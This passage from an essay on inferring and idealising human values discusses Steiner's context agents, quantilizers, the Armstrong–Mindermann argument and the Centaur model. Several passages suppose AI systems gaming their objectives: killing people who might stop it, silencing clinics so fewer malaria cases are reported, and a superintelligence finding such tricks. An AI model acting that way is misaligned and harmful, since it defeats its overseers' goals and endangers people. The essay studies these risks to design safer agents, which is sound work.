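The second premise is the doubtful one. Suppose the shopper gives strangers' interests a weight of 0.4, where 1 is the weight she gives her own. Reading a persuasive novel about self-reliance would halve that weight, and a month of volunteering in a hospital would add 0.3. If she reads the novel first, she ends up at 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, but if she volunteers first, she ends up at 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. Her values therefore depend on the order of her experiences. In general, if f and g are the effects of two experiences on her values v,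 the order makes no difference only if f(g(v)) = g(f(v)).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the theory, explains why this is hard to fix. If a robot's code contains the goal of making paperclips, we can give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal is still there. A person's values aren't written down separately from her other beliefs and habits, so we can't check in the same way whether an improvement preserved them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist might call the book brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. We can't use full information to decide which of these opinions to trust.

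Letting the shopper decide which changes count as improvements has two problems. She may be undecided about that too, and it isn't clear why her present opinions about how to improve should overrule all her other opinions. Asking what her idealised self would choose is circular. It also rules out very little, because almost any process that changes a person's values can leave her approving of the process.

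Carlsmith allows that different procedures may lead to similar answers, or that partial agreement may be enough. Few of a person's possible idealised selves, for example, would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Nearly every well-informed version of a donor would probably stop judging charities by their overheads, though they might disagree about the hospice. Carlsmith thinks the actual person has to choose which version to trust when they disagree. If he is right, Steiner's question has many answers, which agree on some matters and conflict on others.

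### Four things to improve

For a context agent, we also have to say which part of it to improve. Imagine a donor whose starting reward function gives weight only to people and animals in her own town. When she chooses "give to charity", T opens a context containing the two appeals that came in that morning's post, one from a guide dog charity and one from a cat shelter. At present she prefers the shelter. We could improve four different things:

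- *Her models of the world.* With accurate probabilities, she learns that the shelter will close whatever she gives, so she supports the guide dogs.
- *The transitions between contexts.* "Give to charity" now opens a context for comparing causes, and she finds that a local food bank would do more good with her money.
- *Her starting goal.* She now counts everyone equally, wherever they live. But T still shows her only the two appeals, so she never thinks of trachoma.
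- *Her reading of the situation.* She realises that her neighbour, whom she had thought unfriendly, is lonely, and spends the afternoon with him.

She would pay for trachoma treatment only if both her starting goal and her transitions changed. Someone who idealised her by correcting only her beliefs would conclude that she really supports guide dogs.

Her models and her reading of the situation can be improved by making them more accurate. Her starting goal can be judged only by someone's attitudes, and this is where Carlsmith's problems arise. The transitions, T, are a mixture, because better ones might be more skilful, but they also contain much of her decency, such as the assumption that getting groceries means paying for them. If we redesigned T to serve the starting reward function as efficiently as possible, she might steal the groceries.

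### From "do good" to curing malaria

In *Hierarchical planning*, Steiner considers an AI with the goal "do good things". The danger is that it will find the easiest thing that counts as good, then kill people to prevent them from stopping it. This is an extreme case of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. If the AI is a context agent, "do good things" could instead be an action that opens a context for choosing a cause. Choosing malaria opens another context, where the AI makes plans that lead to curing malaria. Killing the people who might interfere needn't be an available action in any of these contexts.

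The research on donors suggests that most people don't work through a chain like Steiner's. Many seem to go straight from "do good" to whichever appeal is in front of them. Committed effective altruists come closer to the chain, so it probably describes someone whose transitions between contexts have already improved. An AI that learned its contexts from ordinary donors might fund whichever appeal it saw, such as one for guide dogs.

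A more basic objection is that the agent never considers plans outside its contexts, and some of those may be far better. A well-meaning person in 1700, for example, had no context that included vaccination. Steiner acknowledges this and replies that curing malaria by a plan people can understand may be a legitimate expression of human values rather than a poor substitute for the best possible outcome. This reply is convincing when people would reject the excluded plans if they understood them, but less so when they would gladly accept them, as with a new vaccine. We could let the agent add an option whenever people approve of it after a full explanation, but we would then face Carlsmith's problem with the novel again, because we would need to decide what counts as a fair explanation.

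Steiner compares the context agent to a cross between existentialist philosophy and a *quantilizer*, a design that Jessica Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a list of plans and the probability that, say, an ordinary person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to some fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

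If q is 0.1, the quantilizer makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was before. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would unexpectedly cause a disaster. The quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 choices, however attractive it looked. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked plan would choose it every time if it looked best. The quantilizer is safer, but it usually misses the best plan.

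A context agent also ignores most extreme plans, but it lacks a quantilizer's guarantee because it still looks for the best policy within each context. If the reward in the malaria context depends on the number of reported cases, the best policy may be to stop clinics from reporting them. Using a quantilizer in each context would help, but the increases in risk multiply. If q is 0.1 for each choice of cause, programme and method, a complete plan could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely, and a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance could happen one time in ten.

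### Giving the model to a more capable AI

Steiner asked what it would mean to give an idealised do-gooder to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If the do-gooder has a utility function, the answer is fairly clear: the AI pursues the same goal by whatever means it can find. But if the do-gooder is a context agent, giving the AI only the starting reward function would leave out everything in the transitions and the more detailed contexts.

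We could give it the whole agent and have it plan no more thoroughly than a person does. It would then behave like a decent person, but we would gain little from its greater abilities. If it searched each context more thoroughly, it would find better ways to distribute mosquito nets, but it would also be better at finding tricks like silencing the clinics. We could also let it improve the contexts and transitions themselves, but then we would have to tell it what counts as an improvement. Steiner left the question open. The safest choice is probably to improve only the agent's factual models and its reading of the situation, because these can be judged without relying on anyone's values. Even that isn't completely safe, because better knowledge can also reveal new tricks.

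### Professor Procrastinate

An idealised person keeps her promises, but an actual person trying to do good may know that she won't. In a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to write a review. She is the best person for the job and could write it on time. But if she accepts, she will keep putting it off and never write it. If she declines, someone else will write an adequate review. Should she accept? We can give the outcomes some invented values:

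| | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 6 |
| Accept and never write it | 0 |

*Possibilists* say that she should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do. *Actualists* say that she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she accepted. More exactly, according to Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism Has Control Issues*, actualists hold that the mere fact that a person would freely do something can sometimes affect her obligations, while possibilists hold that it never can.

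Cohen and Timmerman recount in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that the debate grew out of an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. The professor's case illustrates such an argument. The best course is to accept and write, so she ought to do both. If she ought to do both, it seems that she ought to accept. But accepting would lead to a worse result than declining, so she ought not to accept. Possibilists reject the last step. Actualists usually reject the step before it, and say that she ought to accept and write but ought not to accept.

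Possibilism can give disastrous advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes someone invited to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best for her to go and be pleasant, but if she goes, she will freely get drunk and ruin it for everyone. A possibilist can reply that she is obliged to go and behave, and that declining is best only given that she won't. This is consistent, but only the second part of the reply helps her decide how to answer the invitation.

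In a short introduction to the debate, Timmerman and Cohen raise the main complaint against actualism, which is that it lets people escape their obligations by being unreliable. The professor gets out of the review because she is lazy, while a conscientious colleague would have to accept it. Actualists can answer that she is still to blame for being someone who wouldn't write it. That answer is harder to accept in worse cases. If a man would freely kill two people unless he killed one, actualism seems to imply that he should kill one, although he could kill nobody.

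*Securitism* is a compromise in which what a person should do depends on what they can bring about by forming an intention now. The professor should accept the review if she could resolve today to write it and that resolution would last until the deadline, and otherwise she should decline. The theory handles the killer better, provided he could now form a lasting intention to kill nobody, but it still excuses people whose intentions never last. *Hybridism*, which Timmerman and Cohen defend, separates two questions that the other views answer together, namely what the professor is morally obliged to do and what she should do in practice given how she will behave.

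The dispute is partly about which model of herself the professor should plan with. A possibilist treats writing the review as a future action she can choose, so accepting is worth the larger of 10 and 0, which is 10. An actualist treats it as an event to predict. If the probability that she would write it is p, accepting is worth 10p, and she should accept only if p is more than 0.6. *Probabilism* (2024) proposes a solution for people who think that free choice requires an open future, in which there may be no fact yet about what she would do.

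Smith's adviser would apparently side with the actualist, since he takes the squash player's temper into account. This makes sense when the adviser can't change the person he is advising. But the professor can change p, her chance of writing the review, though she can't change the weather. If p would stay at 0.3, she should decline. If promising a colleague a draft by Friday would raise p to 0.8, and the burden on her is less than 2, she should accept and make the promise.

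## Inferring a person's goals and contexts from behaviour

*Inverse planning* means inferring someone's goals by asking which goals would make their actions sensible for a given kind of planner. But an observer usually doesn't know what kind of planner the person is either. For example, a colleague who has seen Professor Procrastinate accept ten reviews and write none could conclude that she wants to write them but can't make herself start, or that she never meant to write them.

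### A driver who takes the slow line

Imagine a racing driver who reaches a hard corner, where she can take a fast line or a slow one. She takes the slow line and loses the race. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. At least four pairs produce the slow line:

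| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best line for her goal | To lose |
| Always picks the worst line for her goal | To win |
| Takes the slow line whatever her goal | Nothing |
| Tries to pick the best line, but misjudges hard corners | To win |

In the first pair, the slow line has a reward of 1 and the fast line 0, and the planner picks the higher reward. The second pair multiplies the rewards by −1 and has the planner pick the lower one, so it still picks the slow line. In the third pair, the planner follows a fixed routine that doesn't use a reward. Most people would favour the fourth pair, but her choice of line is not evidence for it over the others.

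Watching more races doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible state. Even then, any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same policy. The neighbour who saw the shopper walk past the corner shop had an easier problem because he could assume that she was choosing sensibly.

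### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that outputs a pair needs only a little extra code to output the driver's policy, because it can run the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.
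2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a little extra code to output any of the first three kinds of pair. For the fixed routine, it just calls the policy a planner and adds a reward of zero.
3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so every pair has an opposite of about the same complexity.

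The fourth pair in the table also has such an opposite. There, the driver wants to lose, but her planner reverses her goal and then misjudges hard corners as she tries to win.

In an invented example, the shortest program for the fixed routine might take 1,010 bits and the shortest for the fourth pair 1,300. If every extra bit halves a pair's initial probability, the routine starts out 2²⁹⁰ times as likely as the fourth pair. No observation can change that ratio, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

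Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the others. They argue that it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. It also depends on contested judgements about what counts as a bias. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The conjecture seems plausible, but the fourth step is a problem whether or not it is true. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, a pair with the opposite goal would be almost as simple.

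### Assumptions that help

People often agree about what someone wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a few would be enough to settle what the driver wants. If we assume she usually does better than chance at getting what she wants, we can reject the planner that always picks the worst line. If we assume her goal concerns the result of the race and stays the same throughout, we can reject the wish to lose once we see her take the fast line at easy corners. If we assume she has some goal, we can reject the fixed routine. But her driving can't confirm any of these assumptions, because some version of each pair we reject would fit everything she does.

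Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is even better. We could tell these motives apart if we knew whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. With a computer program we could read the code, but with a person we would first have to identify which brain activity represents the cards.

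### Planners that give up early

Many methods for inferring goals assume that people choose well apart from random slips. This can go badly wrong if some choices are harder than others. Suppose the driver takes the fast line at two easy corners and the slow line at four hard ones, and that an observer initially thinks she is as likely to want to lose as to win. If he assumes that she picks the right line for her goal 90% of the time at every corner, the probability of what he saw is:

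- 0.9² × 0.1⁴ = 0.00008 if she wants to win
- 0.1² × 0.9⁴ = 0.0066 if she wants to lose

He concludes that there is only about a 1% chance that she wants to win. If he assumes instead that at hard corners she mistakes the slow line for the fast one 60% of the time, and the other way round, the probabilities are:

- 0.9² × 0.6⁴ = 0.105 if she wants to win
- 0.1² × 0.4⁴ = 0.0003 if she wants to lose

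The same driving now makes him more than 99% sure that she wants to win.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) derives such mistakes from a model of limited planning. The agent searches for a way to reach its goal, usually exploring the most promising states first. It stops after examining a random number of states and follows a partial plan to one that looks promising. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it searches again. The observer keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does next. The observer doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, because it assumes that the agent doesn't have a complete plan either.

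The researchers tested the method in a maze with three gems and some locked doors, where each key works only once. In one case, the agent uses its key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two more keys first. The agent can no longer reach the gem, but the method correctly infers that the blue gem was its goal.

In a small pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The method's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements. A standard method, which assumes random slips in action, correlated at 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the routes in advance. On one route, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The standard method kept favouring the wrong gem because it treated turning back as another slip.

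In a larger test, the new method ranked the right gem first for 74% of routes after seeing three quarters of each route. Without advance access to the routes, the standard method did no better than guessing, at 33%. But in a taxi task with only 125 states, few enough to solve completely, the standard method was right 92% of the time at that stage and the new one 67%. Many of the routes came from the same planning model the new method assumes, which gave it an advantage. The new method also did fairly well on routes that five people produced, with 79% right in the maze and 73% in a task of spelling words with blocks.

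This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Tan and colleagues supply a short list of possible goals and assume that the agent is trying to reach one of them, which rules out the perverse planner and the fixed routine. These are reasonable assumptions about someone in a maze. Their method also treats every goal as an end in itself, so it could infer that the shopper wants to reach the shop but not that she wants to go there for food.

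### What the driver didn't notice

The racing driver might also lose because she leaves something out of her construal, such as ice on the track. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* infers such omissions from how someone drives. It adds a bias to value-guided construal, so that each kind of object has a weight λ that makes a driver more or less likely to include it. Someone used to driving in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one. The probability of adopting a construal C is proportional to

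exp(VOR(C) + bias(C)),

where VOR(C) is the value of the construal, as before, and bias(C) adds up the weights of the objects it includes. The observer looks for the weights that make the driver's actual journeys most likely.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover each driver's weights from 125 journeys. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to take the cars into account even if they have a bias against noticing them, so the bias has little effect on their driving.

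They also tested whether a method that assumes full attention could explain the driving of someone who tends to ignore ice. They gave the method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver enjoyed it. Its closest imitation was more erratic than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the imitation mostly visited only one of them. A reward function that could assign a separate value to each action in each place would probably have done better, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. The test therefore shows only that a simple liking for ice doesn't explain this driver's behaviour.

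The method also worked in ten scenes recorded from real traffic, where 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the biases of simulated drivers. No one has yet tested it on people's own driving. The method assumes that the observer already knows the reward function and that the driver keeps the same construal for the whole journey. With the racing driver, we would have to assume that she wants to win before we could infer that she hadn't noticed the ice.

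### Looking for contexts

Steiner's fourth question was whether we can infer the contexts people use for certain kinds of plan. An observer of a context agent would have to infer the set of contexts, the transitions between them, and the starting reward function, and neither method does this.

Small experiments might help, though. When the shopper keeps cycling with a broken light, she may dislike deliveries, or her day context may leave out the light. Suppose a neighbour considers these explanations equally likely and tells her she could order in. He thinks she would then order with probability 0.1 if she dislikes deliveries and 0.7 if her context left out the light. If she does order, the probability that it was her context rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%.

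Even this needs a normative assumption. The neighbour takes her choice after the reminder as the better evidence of what she wants, but someone could instead claim that she wanted to cycle until he talked her out of it.

### Competent preferences

In a later series of posts, Steiner proposed a way to infer preferences without assuming that a person has one true set of values. An observer has many partial models of a person and scores each one by the number of bits it saves in predicting the person's behaviour, minus the number of bits needed to describe the model. Steiner calls a preference *competent* if it belongs to a goal-directed model that scores well.

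For example, suppose an observer wants to predict 200 of the driver's choices between two lines. If he guesses at random, recording what she did takes 1 bit per choice, or 200 bits. A model in which she wants to win but misjudges hard corners might give each actual choice a probability of 0.8. Recording the choices would then take log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits each, or 64 bits. That saves 136 bits, so if the model takes 60 bits to describe, its score is 76. A model of a skilled driver who wants to lose might give each actual choice a probability of 0.55. It would save only 28 bits, so if it took 40 bits to describe, its score would be −12.

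A preference can be competent even if the person never satisfies it. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time may still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how he has reacted to having one. A preference that changes with the order in which he hears the arguments would score badly on competence. Competence doesn't measure importance, since he may have consistent preferences about bananas but confused ones about something he cares about deeply.

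The score alone doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A fixed routine that makes the same predictions as the first model would score at least about as well, and so would the model's opposite. Steiner therefore counts only models that are "agent-shaped", but he admits he can't define the term. The definition would have to exclude a driver who always does the opposite of what she wants. It would also have to account for human limits. Steiner could in principle perform some sequence of movements that would cure cancer, but his failure to do so doesn't mean he prefers cancer. For now he relies on common sense about which actions a person really has available.

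It is also unclear how to compare preferences from different models, such as Steiner's liking for dancing and his liking for sugar. *Goodhart*, Steiner's summary post for the series, lists this problem and the search for agent-shaped models among those he hasn't solved.

### Preferences about being modelled

People also care about how others model them. The driver would probably rather be seen as someone who wants to win and misjudges corners than as someone who wants to lose. A smoker may want others to treat his smoking as an addiction rather than something he values. Steiner calls these *meta-preferences* and thinks an AI that learns human values should learn them too, including how people want it to resolve conflicts between their other preferences. It should know, for instance, that he doesn't want to give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar.

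Meta-preferences could supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't. But to infer them from what people say and do, an AI would already need a model of people. Steiner accepts this circularity, and accepts that the result would depend on where the AI starts. He thinks we can want an AI to reason about us in a particular way without having a deep justification. That seems right, since every method of inferring values has to start from some assumption. But his answer is less reassuring if two reasonable starting points lead to very different conclusions about the same person.

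### A meal with a rating of 1,000

People usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a person has true values, and that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of them ends up far from what the person wants. Steiner thinks this reading works when the values are obvious. For example, trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Anyone who modelled the trainers sensibly would infer that they wanted a clean pool.

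In harder cases, he thinks there may be no true values to compare with. He restates the law as the claim that an AI optimising according to one reasonable model of a person tends to produce situations in which other reasonable models disagree with that one.

Suppose an AI has ten models of the shopper's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2, and one rates it at 1,000. All ten rate her usual dinner at 8.

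| | New meal | Usual dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 8 |

An AI that used the mean of the models' ratings would serve the new meal, and one that used the minimum would serve the usual dinner. Steiner wants to give pessimistic models more weight or penalise disagreement between models. He takes very high ratings in unfamiliar situations as a sign that a model has stopped working, and he doesn't expect to find a wonderful outcome among those the models disagree about.

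The right way to combine the ratings depends on what the models represent. If they are equally likely hypotheses about how much she would enjoy the meal, and they measure enjoyment in the same units, then the mean is her expected enjoyment, and someone who accepts expected utility theory should serve the new meal. But if they are different ways of describing her, none of them has a probability of being the true one, and the usual argument for taking the mean doesn't apply. The scale of a utility function is also arbitrary, so dividing every rating in the tenth model by 1,000 would leave the preferences it describes unchanged but reduce the new meal's mean to 1.9.

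Using the minimum rating also requires a common scale, and it lets one bad model block a great improvement. If nine models rated a new vaccine at 9 and one rated it at 1, while all ten rated doing nothing at 2, an AI using the minimum would do nothing. A majority vote among the models would handle both cases sensibly without a common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake in each model, and with three or more options, A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Some pessimism seems justified when a familiar, acceptable option is available and a mistake would be hard to reverse. It offers less guidance when every option is unfamiliar. A commenter on Steiner's summary pointed out that this will sometimes happen, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies.

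### Prediction without explicit goals

A model can also predict people's choices without assigning them any goals. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama on 160 psychological experiments, which they had rewritten as text. The experiments contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people.

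The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave these people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for existing psychological models and 56% for the original Llama (calculated from the reported scores). It did better than the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where both were tested. It also predicted choices in some new experiments, including one whose story had magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35%, so it seems to have learned something specific to people.

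The fine-tuned Llama model would still do very poorly on Steiner's score if judged on these experiments alone. Its advantage over the psychological models is about 0.19 bits per choice, which would total about 2 million bits if it held for all 10.7 million choices. The extra training added about 100 million adjustable numbers, which would take well over a billion bits to write down, not counting Llama itself. This comparison is a little unfair, because the numbers could probably be compressed and Llama can do many other things.

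In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, but they think Centaur could learn to reproduce such results as readily as real ones. They also point out that participants in the original experiments often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, and that nobody has given people the text versions that Centaur reads. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether predicting people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it.

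*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur doesn't use the tasks in the way people do. When other researchers removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the psychological models did. A person who had read the misleading instructions would presumably have behaved differently. Centaur may rely heavily on patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

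Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for finding better explicit models. In their example, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. After they blended the two parts of the rule, it scored 71.7. In this case, at least, a short, readable model could predict as well as Centaur.

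Centaur's success counts against the psychological models it beat, if the aim is to predict choices in experiments like these. It is much weaker evidence that people don't act on goals. Experimenters usually tell participants what to aim for, such as earning points, so Centaur could use a goal without having a separate part that represents it, like the network that learned to make coffee. A better test would change only the goal, for example by announcing halfway through that points now cost money. An agent model can predict the effect by reversing the sign of one reward. Centaur might predict it too, but its performance with misleading instructions gives some reason to doubt it.

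Better prediction would not settle what people want either. A perfect version of Centaur would give an observer the racing driver's whole policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the observer had from the start. The observer would know which line she was going to take at the next corner, but could not tell whether she wanted to win without some assumption about how she plans.
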